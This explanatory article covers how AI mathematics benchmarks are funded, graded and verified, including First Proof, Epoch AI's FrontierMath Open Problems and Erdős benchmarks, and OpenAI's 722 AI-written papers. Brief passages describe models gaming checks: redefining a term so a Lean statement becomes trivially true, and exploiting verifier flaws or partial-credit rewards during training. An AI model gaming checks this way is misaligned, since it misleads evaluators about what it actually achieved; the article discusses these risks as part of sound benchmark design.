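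Marking depends on how much time the authors can spare, and they had marked only 39 of GPT-5.4's answers when Schmitt and colleagues calculated its score. The team predicted the missing marks with a statistical model that estimates each AI's ability and each problem's difficulty. The marks people gave are also uncertain. When two people marked the same answer on the 0-to-3 scale, they agreed exactly 56% of the time and to within one point 90% of the time. Some disagreements arose because the second marker did not know that a theorem cited by the AI was real.

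### First Proof: money for the graders

First Proof began in February 2026 with no funding and no formal grading, according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*. The organisers found that some AI solutions were nearly impossible to check, so they set up a nonprofit foundation and planned a more formal second round.

For that round, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) presents ten results that mathematicians had proved in their own research but not yet published. Each proof was at most eight pages. An expert refereed every human solution, and the authors tried their problems on several models through a service that did not keep the data. These checks eliminated two candidates whose answers followed easily from published work. The models solved none of the final ten.

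Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy estimated that their result took four to five months of serious effort. At $100 an hour, four months of full-time work by two people would cost $128,000, far more than any benchmark has offered for a problem. First Proof got the result for much less because Greene and McCoy had done the work for their own research and could still publish it.

Abouzaid and colleagues mention no fee for the problem authors, who also had to promise not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026. Most mathematicians probably lost no income as a result, but working ten hours a week at Labelbox's advertised maximum of $150 an hour would have paid about $45,000 over that period.

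Howlett reports that First Proof paid its referees, and Abouzaid and colleagues describe "modest research funding" for each one. Thirty referees graded 39 solutions, with at least two reports on each. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading an AI's solution "kind of a painful, thankless task". The project tested an OpenAI model and three systems built by academic teams. It was funded by foundations and by unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, but members of the editorial board received nothing from the companies' donations.

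For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems gave an answer that passed. First Proof repeated the exercise in October with new problems and proofs of up to 12 pages, and each problem was solved by at least one system. The best system, built by the IMProofBench team, solved nine. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, at a total cost of $36. Paying that round's thirty reviewers $100 an hour for two days' work would have cost $48,000.

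First Proof publishes the problems and solutions after each round, so it needs ten new results every time. The next round is due in January 2027.

### Epoch AI pays for a verifier instead of an answer

In early 2026 Epoch AI released a pilot version of FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of 14 problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. By the end of July it had 50 problems. Each has a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed solution is correct, instead of a reference answer that a contributor could get wrong.

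In its call for contributors, Epoch AI asks for problems that at least two professional mathematicians have attempted and whose solution would be worth publishing in a specialist journal. A program must be able to check a solution in under an hour on a typical laptop, and a solution that the program can check must be likely to exist.

If Epoch AI likes a proposal, it discusses the details with the mathematician and offers a paid contract for a package consisting of:

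- a write-up of the problem's history and significance;
- the verifier, with documentation and test cases;
- the prompt, the exact statement that AI systems will receive;
- a short survey about the problem.

The call gives no amounts. The fee depends on how much work the package will take, usually because of how complicated the verifier is. The contributor can agree a fee before writing the program, whereas Soohak's contributors had to finish a problem before finding out whether it would earn anything. The fee doesn't rise if models fail, so the contributor gains nothing by making the problem obscure. A contributor might exaggerate how complicated the verifier needs to be, but Epoch AI can inspect the code far more easily than it could check an unfamiliar proof.

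In the pilot, contributors rated the significance of their own problems. For the full launch in July, an editorial board of three mathematicians reviewed the submissions: Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto and Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis. Contributors who earn the fee therefore no longer judge significance, the quality that is hardest to measure. This separation is one of the remedies in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory.

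Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes four levels of significance for problems. A "Moderately Interesting" problem is at least ten years old, and two independent teams have worked on it. A "Solid Result" would please a strong researcher in the area, and a "Major Advance" would attract attention across a broad field such as number theory. Most mathematicians would want to hear about a "Breakthrough", whatever their field.

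Contributors may also get a solution to a problem they care about. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced that an AI had solved a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and failed to prove. Brian planned to write up the AI's solution for publication, possibly with further results based on its ideas.

### Checking a matrix with 668 rows

One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a table with 668 rows and 668 columns in which every entry is 1 or −1 and any two different rows agree in exactly half of their places.

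Here is a Hadamard matrix of order 4:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

For the second and third rows, the sum is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. The other five pairs of rows also give zero, so the table passes.

A verifier for order 668 can do the same thing. It checks that the table is the right size and that every entry is 1 or −1, then calculates the sum for each of the 668 × 667 ÷ 2 = 222,778 pairs of rows. That takes about 149 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. Finding the matrix by trial and error is hopeless, because there are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ ways to fill in the table.

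The program's author can test it without knowing a solution. The program should accept a known Hadamard matrix of a smaller order and reject the same matrix with one sign changed, since that change moves every sum involving the altered row from 0 to 2 or −2. Epoch AI tests its verifiers on versions of the problems with known solutions and reviews the code with AI help.

Other verifiers are less conclusive. Some problems require a construction that works for every whole number, which no program can check case by case. The solver must submit an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on selected numbers for which nobody knows a construction. Success is strong evidence of a general method but not proof, because the method could still fail on other numbers, as the obvious formula does in FrontierMath's curve problem. Epoch AI reduces this risk by testing numbers too large for a simple search.

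The format also excludes most of mathematics. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Romik gives the example that the benchmark could accept a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but not a proof of it.

### Why Epoch AI removed five problems

Epoch AI's change log records these removals in 2026, apart from problems that somebody had solved:

| Month | Problem | Reason for removal |
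|---|---|---|
| March | Not named in the log | No solution would be publishable in its own right |
| July | Finding a surface with many singular points | Verifier might miss correct solutions |
| July | Recognising knots with unknotting number 1 | Verifier might miss correct solutions |
| July | A Ramsey-style problem about hypergraphs | Not significant enough |
| September | Stretched Littlewood–Richardson coefficients | A counterexample small enough to check may not exist |

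The knot problem, which had been the pilot's example of a potential breakthrough, is to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot comes undone after one strand passes once through another. Much like a wrong reference answer, a verifier that rejects correct solutions makes a problem look hard because nobody can get credit for solving it. Verifiers can also be too lenient. Litt warns that some may turn out to test something weaker than the problem requires, or to have a flaw that a model can exploit. Epoch AI therefore adds a solution to its headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

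Hindsight can also distort judgements of significance, because problems tend to look easier once they are solved. An AI had solved the problem that Epoch AI removed in March. Epoch AI may well have been right that the result was too minor to publish, but removing the problem meant that the solution no longer counted. To avoid downgrading problems later, Epoch AI chooses the lower level whenever more than one seems plausible.

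A problem may also have no solution, or only one too large for the verifier to handle. Epoch AI originally wanted problems that their contributors thought were at least 80% likely to be solvable, but many contributors were very unsure and gave figures between 50% and 80%. Epoch AI now estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems can't be solved in the required form.

The share of impossible problems among the unsolved ones will grow as people or AI solve the others. Suppose 10 of 50 problems are impossible. Once 20 of the other 40 have been solved, a third of the remaining 30 are impossible, and the benchmark looks harder though the problems haven't changed. Audits of older benchmarks revealed a similar build-up of faulty problems among the unsolved ones, but an expert could find and correct the answers to those. Showing that an open problem is impossible may require proving a major theorem.

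One of the problems amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, so it has a solution only if the conjecture is false. According to the conjecture, any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. In papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, as GeekRadar reported that month in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The main result has a proof in Lean.

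In late November the change log had no entry about this problem. Epoch AI's rule is to retire a problem once AI has solved it.

### Who gets the credit

A verifier can confirm that a matrix is correct, but not who found it. Another of the original problems was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose group of symmetries is M₂₃. A team solved it in the summer of 2026 with help from AI. One team member thought it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions, and another stressed that human judgement was important. On 11 August Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans.

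The next day Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI. A researcher at Anthropic had reported the solution and credited three people and Claude, the company's model. Epoch AI relies heavily on solvers' accounts of their methods, and this one came from the company that makes the AI.

On 16 September, Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve alone, and relabelled several problems. Epoch suggests counting problems with the new label as AI solutions when a comparison allows only two categories, so a collaboration that would have counted as a human solution in August could count as an AI solution after the change.

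### Selling the verifiers

Epoch AI is the sole owner of Open Problems, which it developed with a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. It publishes the prompts, sells access to the verifiers and uses the proceeds to expand the collection. The main expense is paying mathematicians. Any organisation can buy access, and Epoch AI has promised not to give anyone exclusive rights. As of late November 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer.

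If a verifier accepts a solution, the buyer must tell Epoch AI and the problem's contributor, and all three then have joint rights to publish it. The contributor remains free to work on the problem. These terms are much more generous than Soohak's contract, under which authors gave up all rights to their problems.

The value of access to a verifier depends on the problem. Any competent programmer could write the Hadamard verifier in a few minutes. A verifier that relies on specialised mathematical software would take much longer to reproduce, which is also why its author earns more. People without access can email a solution to Epoch AI, which will try to run the verifier for them, while buyers can check thousands of attempts a day themselves.

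A buyer could also use the verifier to reward a model during training, as developers do with reference answers. A model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, so the buyer could start with easier versions, such as Hadamard matrices of order 12 or 20, and gradually increase the size.

Rewarding partial success would be riskier. In a random table of order 668, about 3% of the pairs of rows agree in exactly half their positions. A model could earn more reward by raising that share with a method that never reaches 100%. If the verifier had a flaw, training would also reward the model for exploiting it.

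Training a model on an open problem damages the benchmark less than training it on a problem with a known answer, because the model has no answer to memorise and any solution it finds is a new discovery. But success might reflect months of practice on that one problem, so it would be weaker evidence that the model could solve others. Epoch AI's published purchase conditions cover reporting and publishing solutions but do not mention training.

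### Erdős problems in Lean

Paul Erdős often offered prizes for solutions to his problems, with larger sums for those he considered harder or more important. Bloom runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, and in August 2026 he chose 68 open conjectures, some of which still carry large prizes, for another benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them.

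Nobody had to write new problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom need no custom verifiers because they require every solution in Lean. An AI can prove or disprove a conjecture, so false conjectures are solvable too. A program called Comparator checks that the submission proves the original statement, since a model could otherwise redefine a term to make the conjecture trivially true.

Lean also makes the task harder because a formal proof can be far longer than the ordinary one. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relied on. A model can therefore solve an Erdős problem and still fail the benchmark because the Lean proof is too long for it to write out.

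Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, which had $300 and 72 hours per conjecture. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five. Money that once went to problem writers now goes to computing, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture solved.

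By 29 October the number of solved conjectures had risen to 17, a quarter of the benchmark. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month of more than 700 AI-written papers. The models that Epoch AI had tested by then could not have been trained on these solutions, because their training data ended in June at the latest. Later models may have been trained on them. To compare those models fairly, Epoch AI would have to exclude the solved conjectures, leaving only 51.

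A score of 3% in September was therefore a poor guide to what a developer could do with an unreleased model and its own budget. OpenAI's release does not fairly measure AI's success rate on the 68 conjectures either. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made publishable progress on about 9% of the problems. A fixed list like Bloom's has the advantage that failures count too.

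### Paying mathematicians to read AI's proofs

OpenAI published the 722 papers on 6 October and withdrew three the next day. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), traces the withdrawals to a sign error. The model had used +1 where the paper's own convention required −1. This made a nonzero count appear to be zero, and a theorem that the proof relied on no longer applied. Two other papers used the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 papers.

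On 15 October the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics and science, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians check, understand and extend AI's results. OpenAI pledged $5 million and is also contributing models and computing power. Anthropic's $5 million includes computing power and access to Claude, so not all of the $15 million is cash. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presents OpenAI's pledge as a response to criticism from mathematicians.

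theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, worked out that OpenAI's pledge comes to about $7,000 a paper, or perhaps seven days of an expert consultant's time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) gives the number of papers left after the withdrawals as 719, which supports the figure.

If each of the 30 referees in First Proof's second round worked for two eight-hour days, they spent a total of about 12 hours on each of the 39 solutions. At the same rate, checking 719 papers would take about 8,800 hours and cost $880,000 at $100 an hour. But First Proof's solutions were at most 12 pages long, and the referees had human proofs to compare them with. OpenAI's longer papers could take many times as long. Justin Solomon, an associate dean of engineering at MIT, admitted that he gave up within the first few pages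 of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

About 42% of the main results came with Lean material, according to 凤凰网. Where Lean has checked the whole proof, a reader hardly needs to look for wrong signs and can concentrate on the main idea and where else it might work. The Simons Foundation will administer the money, which is for workshops, conferences and similar activities, so readers are unlikely to earn a set fee for each paper or a bonus for each mistake they find.
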